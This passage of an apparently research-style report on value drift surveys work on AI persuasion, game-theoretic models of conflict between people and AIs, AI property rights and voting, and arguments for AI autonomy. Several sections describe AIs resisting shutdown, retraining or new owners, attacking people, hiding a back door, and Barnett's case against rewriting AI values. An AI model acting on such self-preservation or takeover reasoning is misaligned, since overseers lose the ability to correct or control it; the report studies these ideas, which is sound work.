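An assistant that slows every change in its user's values also blocks changes the user would have approved of. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, transform what a person values in ways she can't foresee. They also draw on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a rational choice should give weight to one's past, present and future selves. An assistant that learns only from the past gives no weight to the future self.

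### Which changes people would endorse

Suppose two men come to care about farm animals and start donating to protect them. One has visited farms and read the arguments on both sides. The other is lonely and talks every night with a companion chatbot that becomes warmer whenever he agrees with it. Their donations look the same, but only the first man's change in values is clearly one he would approve of after informed reflection.

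*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws the same distinction in economic terms, between satisfying a preference that an AI has induced and serving a commitment that a person holds on reflection and can revise. An AI delegate might even pursue the person's stated aim while gradually making it harder for them to change it.

But deliberate influence isn't always wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that public health workers try to change smokers' preferences because addiction and misinformation helped form them. Medical ethics similarly separates a patient's autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness has produced. The AI conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories may also have changed people's views in ways many of them would endorse.

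*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose answers to moral questions change over time. Some have reconsidered, and an AI trying to follow its user's values should follow their new view. Others are merely inconsistent, and the AI may do better to ignore the change. The answers alone don't show which is which, so telling them apart requires knowing in each case why the person's answers changed.

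An AI could avoid this weakness by following what its principal would want on reflection, whatever she says today. A rival could then redirect it only with arguments that would survive that reflection. Wei Dai had objected to Christiano that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect her mistakes, which unaligned AI systems could exploit. Christiano answered that by "preferences" he usually means preferences on reflection.

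Another participant objected that a person who had reflected would disagree with her present self about many things, so an AI that followed her reflective conclusions would often make her unhappy now. Christiano replied that a person's actual preferences are what matter, and that her conclusions after reflection are only one way to capture them. He conceded that any particular process of reflection could fail. For example, a person might become selfish while reflecting and end up opposed to what she values now. He still thinks some ideal process of reflection is the best mechanism people can hope for, because any improvement could become part of the process. But an AI that guesses what a person would conclude, or chooses what she reads while she makes up her mind, would gain a new way to influence the result.

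None of the studies tests whether people endorse the changes. Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they stood by their new ratings once they knew the chatbot's aim. It is hard to judge from outside whether they would have, because the chatbot was also instructed to make their ratings more reflective and better justified. Rahman and colleagues told participants the real purpose at the end and let them withdraw their data, but that doesn't show whether participants approved of the shift. Sharma and colleagues come closest by counting regrets, though regrets can reveal only some of the changes that people reject.

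Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could tell participants what the chatbot had been trying to do, give them the best arguments on both sides, wait a few weeks and ask which rating they wanted to keep. Changed values might affect that answer too, so the researchers could also ask participants, before they use the chatbot, what kinds of influence they would accept, and then judge the chatbot by those standards.

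### From two weeks to thirty years

The effect of repeated AI use on people's values would depend on how fast each shift fades. If each conversation shifts a person's values by s, and a fraction k of the total shift fades before the next conversation, the total levels off at s/k. For example, if a weekly conversation moves a rating by half a point, the total levels off at one point when half of it fades each week, and at five points when only a tenth does.

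In the American experiment, almost all of the effect disappeared before the next task, so k would be close to 1 and the effects of repeated use would not accumulate. But someone who consulted an assistant before every decision would still make every decision under its influence, even if her values returned to normal each evening.

In Hong Kong, the effect faded little in two weeks. But people who hear similar arguments again probably change less each time. Otherwise, a shift of half a point a week that never faded would take a person from the average starting rating of 7.5 to the bottom of the scale in about three months, which is hard to believe. Teng and colleagues say that only longer studies can show whether the effect persists, grows or weakens over months or years.

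The effect of AI use on how the world's resources are used also depends on whether people's values shift in the same direction. The Hong Kong chatbot made some people stricter and others more lenient, and across a whole society such shifts would partly cancel out. The three American assistants all moved people in the same direction. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and at that scale weak persuasion in one direction could change the overall mix of values more than strong persuasion in many directions.

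Participants in both experiments also judged strangers' behaviour or other people's dilemmas, with nothing of their own at stake. Outside the laboratory, people hear from family, colleagues and other AI systems, any of which might undo or strengthen an assistant's influence. Values change between generations even without AI, so a study lasting decades would need a comparison group of people who rarely used it, and they may soon be hard to find.

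Participants in the two experiments rated acts and answered questionnaires, but neither experiment recorded whether they later donated, invested or voted differently. A study that randomly gave some people an AI assistant for a year and compared their spending with that of people who weren't given one would come much closer to measuring value drift.

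## Whether property rights, trade and democracy would protect people

People who can no longer correct the AI systems around them might still keep their homes, savings and shares. Many pensioners live safely in foreign countries where they can't vote and barely speak the language, because the local courts and police protect their bank accounts too. Several writers think people could live among advanced AI systems with similar protection.

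### Law instead of shared values

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that people needn't much care what robots want if robots get it by trading under a law that both sides accept. He was responding to a 2009 workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson compares the question to choosing a new country. People who had to leave their own would look for a place where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap, and theft and violence were rare. They would hardly choose by how the residents had answered a survey about values.

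Hanson says that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, as they would any trading partner. Later, he says, people will be more like retirees, with few skills to sell, and will mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves, he expects people's "retirement income" to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich universe.

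Hanson allows that values matter a little. Newcomers who love the same hiking trails, for example, will crowd them. He expects such effects to be small, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to compete with people for land and energy, which would make the effects large.

Law protects people only if those who could break it have reasons not to. Hanson notes that newcomers could vote to overturn the law, or revolt if unhappy. One reader objected that fair markets have existed only where nobody was strong enough to cheat, and that the real fear is of a single system seizing all power. Another asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law wouldn't give them other good values too.

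### Why both sides might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to look for such reasons. They consider AI systems that have goals their makers didn't intend, can anticipate what people will do, and are strong enough that they might win a conflict but aren't sure to.

Under current law, AI systems are property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI has reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals once the company shuts it down. The company can call on the police and perhaps the army. In the model, people "attack" by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AIs, and AIs attack by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

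| What happens | AIs get | People get |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only people attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Neither attacks, and they don't trade | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Neither attacks, and they trade for long enough | over 5,000 | over 5,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, without trade, the AIs do better by attacking, whether or not people attack. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys wealth, and that attacking is better than having to defend. They accept that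 other models are possible.

Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A law against deleting them might help a little. If it required people to leave working AIs a payoff of 1,500 and keep 3,500 for themselves, the AIs would obey, because fighting would bring them only 1,000.

But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, which would leave people with less than 2,999. People would get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, so they would do that instead, and the AIs would then attack. People also lose something whenever they treat the AIs better, so the AIs would doubt that the protection would last.

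### How trade could keep the peace

A contract can make both sides better off. For example, people might give an AI computing time for its own projects, and in return the AI might design a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein argue that the AI would need the right to enforce such contracts, to own property so that nobody could take its earnings, and to sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have these rights.

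A contract in which each side promised never to destroy the other would be worthless, because no court would survive a breach to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, which the two sides can repeat. In the model, each trade brings each side 3 units, while an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than a successful surprise attack would have brought.

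This total counts a gain in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to an AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than an attack is worth. At 0.01%, the series is worth 30,000. So the patience that would help an AI build wealth faster than human savers would also give it more reason to keep the peace.

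Even patient traders will attack if they expect the other side to attack. Let V be the value of long-run trade and q the probability that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace is the better choice if

q × V > q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000.

Each side must be at least 91% sure that the other will cooperate if V is 5,100, but only 17% sure if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights before AIs become dangerous, partly to show that people intend to trade.

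There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both sides had work or goods to offer, which may not be true of people and advanced AI.

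### Peace with a smaller share

Trade might prevent a war but still cause value drift. In the model's best outcome, both sides have more than 5,000, so about half of all wealth serves the AIs' goals, which by assumption differ from people's.

Salib and Goldstein give another example of why both sides would prefer a deal to a war. If war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more. But the terms change as one side gets stronger. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. Both sides would then accept a peace that left people with anything from 8% to 28%, even if they had started with nearly everything.

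AIs could also gain a larger share of wealth without threatening anyone. If they earned and kept most of the economy's growth, people would become richer while their share shrank. Hanson's retirees might be happy with that, but a conservationist who wanted a fixed part of the world to stay wild might not be. The conservationist may still prefer the trade, since the alternative in the model is a war that people could lose.

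AIs could also use their earnings to become strong enough that they no longer need peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. They would bar AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves. They suggest, as a last resort, a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. These safeguards need regulators who can detect and punish violations, so this version of the proposal works only if people keep some control over AI.

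### If people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that trade would stop protecting people once they had nothing to offer. AIs might buy land and minerals from them for a while, but after that people would need to sell their labor.

Trade could protect people even if AIs were better at every job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might need only half an hour to prepare her own tax return, but she still pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

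Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people's property could be safe even then. He points out that Alaska's property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states could change the constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that people everywhere would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

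When the Bolsheviks seized factories and farm produce after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%, though a civil war was also under way. Assadi argues that AIs with wages and savings would fear a similar collapse if people's property were seized. On this argument, property rights could protect people even if AIs didn't like them or need their work, and people could live entirely on income from land and shares.

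Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, but Assadi thinks property rights would push companies to improve those goals. A company could recover its training costs only if its AI chose to hand over some of its wages, so the company would have a strong reason to build an AI that wanted to do so.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan objected that a company that could make an AI give away its wages could probably make it do whatever people wanted, so property rights would matter much less. Assadi answered that the first AIs will probably be easy to align, but that later ones may drift as developers copy some kinds more than others, and property rights would protect people after that happened. If alignment were hard from the start, companies would have little reason to build AIs that kept their own wages.

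### Could AIs exclude only humans?

Filan's main objection was that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing, a rule that working AIs would have little reason to fear. Assadi replied that today's best AIs will eventually become obsolete and live on their savings, like people. An AI that expected this would not want to set a precedent for taking property from those who don't work. Filan suggested that AIs might avoid obsolescence because they are easier to upgrade than people. Assadi answered that people might be upgraded as well, and that even AIs that didn't fear obsolescence might depend on weaker AIs, which could demand higher wages or stop working.

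The abolition of slavery shows that a society can end one kind of property without destroying the rest. Assadi compares it with his proposal that companies no longer own their AIs. If AIs accepted that change without fearing for their own savings, they might also accept a rule that only AIs can own land. This would depend largely on whether they believed that no other property would be taken.

Assadi considers whether AIs might prefer other arrangements to property law. An AI that quickly became far stronger than everyone else would not need property law. He puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that could produce such an AI at 5–10%. A group of AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need it either, but he expects AIs to keep secrets from each other and to struggle to bind their future selves. They might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them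 could hide a back door in it. He thinks AIs are most likely to unite against people if people deny them rights, and cites the massacres that have followed slave revolts.

This protection also depends on how much people own. Suppose AIs would lose 5% of their own wealth if they seized all human property, because investors would lose confidence. If people owned 40 of the world's 100 units of wealth, the AIs would gain 40 and lose 3. If people owned only 3 units, the AIs would gain 3 and lose almost 5. The fear of being next could therefore protect a small human share better than a large one, unless people used the extra wealth to defend their property.

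### How weaker groups have fared

Strong groups have often dispossessed weaker ones, but Assadi argues that the worst cases mostly involved groups without a shared legal system. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't steal his cart. Even conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule until 1948. His clearest example of a total seizure that benefited the victors is Tasmania, where British settlers met people with very simple technology and no central authority that could negotiate. He concludes that people are safest if many kinds of AI develop gradually within human institutions.

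The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had treaties with the United States government and had taken up modern farming. Andrew Jackson's administration took their lands anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was against America's interests, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the wars that followed were costly. He blames the removal on racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. But the prospect of these costs to America didn't protect the Cherokee.

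Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which Assadi thinks worked well for many tribes, is also a warning about value drift. Jefferson wanted Native Americans to farm more efficiently so that they would need far less land and the government could take most of the rest without harming them. If the policy had worked as he intended, they might have been better off while controlling only a small part of the land they had owned.

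Salib and Goldstein also cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign traders became wary of doing business in Portugal, much as one would expect from Assadi's argument, but the church had the power to continue and used the money to find more victims. The whole country bore the costs, while the Inquisition kept the gains.

### When the law itself changes

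People could also lose property legally. Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their co-authors expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and that influence could extend to property law. A government that no longer needed people's work might tax unused land or limit what people could leave to their children. These changes might not look like theft, and some might be popular.

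A small yearly tax on idle owners would alarm working AIs less than a sudden seizure would, but over decades it would reduce people's share just as a manager's yearly rent does. AIs that expected to become idle owners would have a reason to oppose the tax, but they might instead persuade the government to exempt them.

Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign firms and immigrants often keep their property even though they cannot vote, because governments benefit from trading with them and would lose that benefit by taxing them too heavily. Governments would not have this reason to protect people who had nothing left to sell.

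### Would markets and democracy adapt?

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets under democratic government are the best way to manage even the far future. They compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who saw that industry was concentrating wealth and predicted a crisis, but voters and markets adapted and wages rose. Rockefeller and Carnegie won enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Resources moved through trade to whoever could use them best, and the American government broke up Standard Oil.

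This history is a good reply to the fear that whoever gets rich first will own everything forever. But it is less reassuring for people who hope to keep their own share, since they could lose it in the same way. Fortunes may also last longer in the future. Christiano argued that large fortunes shrink partly because their owners die. Goldstein and Salib welcome much longer lives because they think people who expect to live for millennia will care more about the distant future, but those people could also keep their fortunes for millennia.

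Goldstein and Salib also answer the argument that governments funded by AI taxes would neglect their citizens, as some oil-rich states do. They say the theory behind this argument concerns states that get their income from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. Privately owned AI, they argue, would belong to citizens, who could refuse to pay their taxes or threaten to stop production. This is a fair point about ownership, but citizens can stop production only if they can still switch off the AI systems.

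Their stronger argument is about what leaders must do to stay in power. Suppose a government has 1,000 units to spend in a country of 1,000 people. A dictator who needs the support of ten generals can give each of them 100. An elected leader who needs 501 voters could give each of them only about 2, so spending the money on a vaccination programme worth 5 to everyone would win more support. The same reasoning applies whether the money comes from workers or machines. Even if a single company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over, and the people who received the money would remain the economy's main customers.

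If voters can take over an AI company without frightening other investors, a legislature influenced by AIs could use the same power to take idle people's land. Democracy would then protect people only as long as they kept a majority of the votes and officials and security forces carried out the result.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that anyone could make society's values permanent. That would take an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and the separation of powers exist to prevent one. Their standard for success is broader than preserving today's values. They imagine a vast civilisation in which humans and many kinds of AI trade and govern together. Such a future could satisfy nearly everyone in it, even if most of its resources served aims that nobody alive today holds.

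### AI voters

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could break democracy if each AI had a vote. Copying an AI is far cheaper than raising a child, and its maker can shape its opinions much more precisely than parents can shape a child's. AIs could soon outnumber human voters, and whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election.

Goldstein and Salib would deny the vote to AIs that simply do what a particular person wants, since that person would in effect vote twice. AIs with aims of their own might vote under special rules. The law could limit how many copies they make, require each new AI to have basic liberal values or randomly varied political views, or cap the AIs' total share of the vote. Goldstein and Salib would write many of these rules into the constitution, so that an ordinary majority couldn't remove them.

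A cap would still leave AIs with a lot of influence. If they held 20% of the votes and voted the same way, they could win with the support of just over 37.5% of human voters. On questions that divided people evenly, such as how heavily to tax inherited land, the AIs would decide the outcome. Goldstein and Salib argue that everyone would have reason to accept rules against such abuses if gaming the vote took a lot of resources, had uncertain results, and could destroy the wealth that democracy makes possible. AIs that didn't need human cooperation would have less to lose, and so less reason to accept the rules.

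## Whether values would drift as far without AI

Courts, trade and elections might keep people safe and rich while the world's resources gradually came to serve values that nobody alive today holds. People could also lose control of powerful AI systems without any change in what their resources are used for. Values could therefore drift or stay the same whether or not people keep control of AI.

| | Resources keep serving the same values | Resources come to serve other values |
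|---|---|---|
| People keep control of AI | A charity's trustees use AI to sort applications and can drop it at any time. Forty years later the charity still funds the same clinics. | Every AI tool follows its instructions, but the people giving them want different things from their grandparents. |
| People lose control of AI | An AI that nobody can switch off goes on spending a dead man's fortune as he wished. | AI systems run the economy, and their goals move away from people's. |

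In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a reader asked Barnett (2025) where independent AIs would come from. Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, where Assadi works, replied that an AI built to serve a billionaire might carry on after the man's death. It might resist anyone who tried to shut it down or give it a new owner, since either would stop it from doing what he wanted. The heirs and the courts would then have lost control of his fortune, but the money would still serve the same values as before.

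Barnett thinks something similar could happen while the man is alive. If his values changed drastically, the AI might treat him as a different person and keep acting on his old values. Losing control would then prevent drift, but he would probably not welcome it, because he could no longer put his new values into effect.

Drift under well-controlled tools is the more familiar case, since most technologies have changed what people want while remaining under human control. Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* builds on a list of ways values change that Rescher drew up more than fifty years earlier. People can adopt or abandon a value. A value can also spread to other groups, rise or fall in rank, extend to new things, or come with a higher or lower standard for satisfying it. Suppose hospitals adopt an AI that finds illnesses early and does nothing without a doctor's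 approval. If most people then stay healthy until 100, they may see the care their grandparents considered good as neglect. They may also admire courage in illness less and extend their idea of medical privacy to everything their watches record. Public spending will follow these changes, even though people still control the AI.

In 2023, Barnett described a scenario that combines lost control with value drift, and Kulveit later quoted it against him in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. AI and robots go from producing 10% of GDP to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire and hold power in title only. At first almost all the AIs are content to work for them, although their values don't fit the job perfectly. Environmental pressures and cultural evolution then change those values until the AIs decide to follow their own rules. Barnett stressed that this outcome needed no deception and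 happened despite near-perfect alignment. He called it very bad and somewhat likely, but less likely than not, mainly because people could use AI to predict the problem and advise them on avoiding it.

### What has to be true for lost control to cause drift

The dead man's AI shows that drift doesn't follow from lost control alone. Four further premises would do it:

1. The AI systems that people can't correct direct a large part of the world's resources.
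2. Their goals differ from the stakeholders' goals, or come to differ, or the systems keep some of what they manage.
3. Nothing else brings the resources back, such as a court, a competitor with loyal AI, or customers who leave.
4. The departures add up instead of cancelling out.

Some evidence supports the premise about goals, such as the simulated portfolio managers that moved away from their instructions under pressure. The premise about how errors add up gets less attention but can make a large difference. In the world where 60 units serve families' comfort and 40 serve wild places, every AI manager might misdirect a tenth of its money. If the families' managers send theirs to wild places and the conservationists' managers send theirs to the families, the result is 58 and 42, a drift of only 2%. If all of them send it to data centres, the result is 54, 36 and 10, a drift of 10%. Managers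 that are copies of a few models are more likely to err in the same direction.

Even if all four premises hold, they establish only that values drift after people lose control. To blame AI for the drift, one must also show that values would have drifted less, or in a better direction, without it. The drift can be called a loss only if one shows that the stakeholders would not endorse it.

### No generation has chosen its future

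Garfinkel's point that nobody chose farming or slavery suggests that a world without AI could also change in ways nobody chose. He allows that a few groups, such as the early Christians, had a fairly lasting influence. Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, the most serious attempt to describe a possible future in detail, is about a world run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains. The values in that world descend directly from human ones, yet it has many features that most people today would not endorse.

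Garfinkel's sharper worries are about people's say over their own lives and a missed chance to coordinate, but he also worries that future people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.

These worries could come true without value drift, and values could drift without them. If AI changed what people wanted and then gave it to them, values could drift completely without leaving anyone dissatisfied. If unstoppable AI systems kept serving the wishes of the dead, values would not drift, but living people might have no say over anything. Garfinkel also thinks all three worries could come true even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend. He compares a failure to coordinate over AI with the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control. The plan failed because of politics, and the design of the bombs had little to do with it.

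Garfinkel doubts that changes in values have driven most historical change. The shift from hunting and gathering to farming wasn't caused by people becoming less egalitarian, more accepting of slavery or more willing to risk disease. Their values did change, but to a significant degree because of new technology and new ways of making a living. He estimates that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

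One participant in the discussion offered India and China as a counterexample. Over centuries, far more Indians than Chinese have been vegetarian, even where climate and crops are similar, and the difference now affects how many animals live on factory farms. Garfinkel agreed that such variation can matter and last, as the religious divide between Europe and the Middle East has for more than a thousand years. But he thinks technology matters more over long periods because it favours some kinds of society over others. He added that random variation might become more important if competition between societies became much weaker.

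If Garfinkel is right, whether values would drift as far without AI depends on what "without AI" means. Values would probably drift much less in a world that stopped all invention today than in one that kept developing every technology except AI. AI could also cause a great deal of drift by speeding up technology, even if every system remained obedient.

### Does AI add anything except speed?

Hanson expects machines to take people's jobs but doesn't see how that would make value drift much worse. In a passage quoted in Garfinkel's thread, he writes that human culture can already produce a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit. Genetic engineering will widen the range, and ems may widen it further by editing their own minds. AI could in principle hold any values. In the shorter run, though, Hanson expects AI systems to fill roles near humans or roles that humans once held, which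 would keep their values fairly close to ours.

Hanson grants that AI may speed up change, and that faster change makes drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates. A discount rate measures how quickly someone's concern for the future fades with distance. Suppose the fit between the world and a person's values shrinks at a yearly rate d, and her concern shrinks at a yearly rate r. The average fit over the future, weighted by how much she cares about each year, is

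average fit = r / (r + d).

Suppose d is 0.2% a year without AI and 2% a year with it. The fit would then halve in about 350 years without AI, but in about 35 years with it.

| Her discount rate | Roughly how far ahead she cares | Average fit without AI | Average fit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 1 year | 99.8% | 98% |
| 1% a year | 100 years | 83% | 33% |
| 0.01% a year | 10,000 years | 4.8% | 0.5% |

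AI makes little difference to someone who thinks only about next year, while someone who cares about the next century loses half of what she hoped for. Someone who cares about the next ten thousand years loses almost everything with or without AI. AI lowers what she can expect by only about 4 percentage points, but that is nine tenths of the little she could expect without it.

Hanson adds that altruistic discount rates should follow the speed of change instead of the calendar. If AI makes everything happen ten times as fast and the woman in the middle row raises her rate from 1% to 10%, her average fit is 83%, the same as without AI. This is reasonable if she cares about a certain number of future generations and those generations also come ten times as fast. It is less reasonable if she cares about her grandchildren, who will still live for about 80 years and would see as much change in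 that time as eight centuries used to bring.

One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a post by the AI researcher Katja Grace about her conversation with Hanson, describes value drift as a misalignment between future and present society that AI only makes happen sooner. On this view, aligning individual AI systems would do nothing to solve value drift, and people would have much less time to deal with it.

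Hanson thinks people fear AI partly because they treat it as an alien "other". Carlsmith tries to reconstruct this charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* On his reading, people expect AIs to be more likely than future humans to murder, steal or overthrow governments, and more likely to create a future without value. Hanson believes both expectations are wrong, which would leave only partiality towards one's own kind. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for the claim that AIs will be human-like. An AI could learn to do an accountant's job without learning to care about what accountants care about, and the laws that restrain it today might not do so once AIs hold most of the hard power.

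One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it had missed part of Hanson's argument. Clever people could in theory band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as one group with common interests. AIs may not see themselves as one group either. That would make an organised takeover less likely, and resources might be spread among many AI values instead of one, but the stakeholders' share could shrink just as far.

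Hanson (2025) returns to the comparison with human descendants in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He paraphrases them as arguing that you can learn little about what a mind will want in a different environment from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. Nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection, for example, that people would like ice cream or sex with contraception. Hanson's title suggests the objection that this reasoning would condemn nearly any change. The human examples help his side, since they show that people's behaviour departed from what had shaped it when their surroundings changed, long before there was any AI.

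### How far human nature holds values in place

Garfinkel does not accept Hanson's conclusion. He thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, which AI systems need not share. This gives people who worry that future agents will have very different and bad values good reason to focus on AI. When a participant asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, Garfinkel answered that they certainly would not. The participant thought that the values of people 150,000 years ago, people today and even Hanson's ems did not differ all that much on an absolute scale.

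A simple model shows how much an anchor of this kind matters. Suppose each generation's values differ from the last generation's by a random step of typical size 1. Without an anchor, the typical distance from the start is the square root of the number of generations, or 10 after 100 generations and 100 after 10,000. If biology cancels a tenth of the accumulated distance in each generation, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3. AI models succeed each other far faster than human generations do, so without such an anchor they could drift as far in decades as people would in millennia.

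Hanson's remarks about genetic engineering matter here because people who could redesign their own or their children's brains could loosen the anchor of human nature without AI. Garfinkel's reply is therefore strongest for the near future and for societies that don't alter human nature. AI might also make the technology for altering it arrive sooner.

The drift formula measures how far a world drifts but not in which direction. In the earlier example, 60 units go to the families and 40 to wild places at the start. Without AI, 20 units might move from the families' comfort to wild places. With AI, the same 20 units might move to data centres built for their own sake. Drift is 20% in both cases, but only in the first do all the resources still serve something that some people valued at the start. So even if human values could drift just as far without AI, as Hanson claims, it doesn't follow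 that they would become equally strange.

Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether upbringing could give AI something like the human anchor. One said that raising children works because the brain's structure limits what they can learn, so the same upbringing would not produce a trustworthy AI unless its makers copied those limits. Another replied that imitation seems to be working for language models so far, and that human values will anchor AI while people remain a large part of the economy. If so, the anchor would weaken as AI systems came to work mainly with each other.

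### The last chance to take control

Several people answered Garfinkel by conceding that humanity has never controlled its future but arguing that AI still threatens something important. One said that misaligned AI could destroy humanity's potential to take control, which matters even if nobody has used it yet. Another made the stronger claim that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so shaping that transition is humanity's only chance to steer the future.

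The stronger claim was presented as less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several. But so much would depend on it that it might justify doing most work on AI risk on the assumption that it is true. As an invented example, if such work is worth 1 unit if other chances will come and 20 units if none will, a 10% chance that none will contributes 2 of the expected 2.9 units, more than two thirds. The weakness of this argument is that almost any unlikely claim can dominate such a calculation if the assumed stakes are large enough.

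Later generations have been able to undo much of what earlier ones did, as when they abolished slavery. People may lose this ability if AI systems that nobody can correct hold most of the power. Even if values then drifted no further than they would have without AI, the result would be worse because nobody could reverse it.

Garfinkel qualifies his own version of the worry, saying that missing the chance to coordinate is a loss only if the generation that took it would choose a better future than would come about otherwise. Someone who distrusts today's governments, for example, might be glad if they never settled anything permanently.

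### Whether to mind if values change

Christiano lists drift over generations among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. People who start with 99% of the world's resources can copy an AI's strategy perfectly and still have grandchildren who use the resources for something else, while the AI's aims stay the same. Suppose people hold on to their 99%, but each generation keeps 90% of the values of the one before. After ten generations, about 35% of the world's resources serve the original values and about 64% serve values that later generations adopted. The AI still has 1%, so nearly all of the loss to the original values comes from changes in what the owners' descendants value.

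Whether those 64 or 65 units are a loss depends on how one feels about descendants. Christiano would "pay it forward" to later humans, which suggests letting them inherit the world without having to keep our values, as our ancestors did for us. He is less sure he would do the same for AI.

Barnett would extend the same generosity to AI, at least if it gains influence peacefully. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls while they live well alongside AIs. He would not call it peaceful if AIs stole people's wealth or made the planet too hot for them. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* he asks why anyone who lets a child grow up, gain an adult's freedoms and become powerful should refuse the same to an equally sophisticated AI merely because it is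 not biological.

The usual answer is that children tend to grow up to value things that matter, while AIs might care only about calculating digits of pi. Barnett sees little reason to expect AIs to be like that. He thinks highly advanced AIs will probably have complex preferences and may well be conscious, partly because consciousness is widespread among animals, which suggests it is useful. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is satisfying preferences, whoever has them. On that view, much of what this report calls value drift is not a loss, as long as the new values belong to beings whose preferences count.

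Barnett accepts practical reasons for caution, since people have far more experience raising children than building AI. He wants to grant AIs freedoms gradually and restrict those that behave dangerously. But he objects to treating a difference in values as sufficient reason to delete or rewrite an AI. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them, then forcibly rewrite her preferences when she develops a harmless wish to collect paperclips. Most people would find that horrifying, and he thinks the only salient difference in the AI case is what the mind is made of.

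A reader doubted that AIs would gain much under Barnett's proposal. The reader argued that the aristocracy's share fell because other people earned wages, whereas AIs would probably earn little more than their running costs, and people would start out owning everything. Barnett replied that freed slaves also began with almost nothing and supported themselves by working. He also thinks AIs could earn more than their running costs until they flood the labour market, or for longer if regulation limits their numbers. If the reader is right, peaceful coexistence would cause little drift, which would weaken both the fear of it and Barnett's reason for welcoming it.

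Kulveit contrasts Barnett's earlier description of AI disempowerment as very bad with his later support for speeding it up. Barnett answers that his views have changed, but less than Kulveit infers. He still largely agrees with the 2023 scenario as a guess at how things could go wrong, but says he should have made clear that he objects mainly to violent takeovers. He thinks peaceful ones will probably be morally good or at least neutral. When a reader asked about AIs that legally bought up farmland until people starved, Barnett agreed that this would be bad but thought it unlikely because he expects so much wealth.

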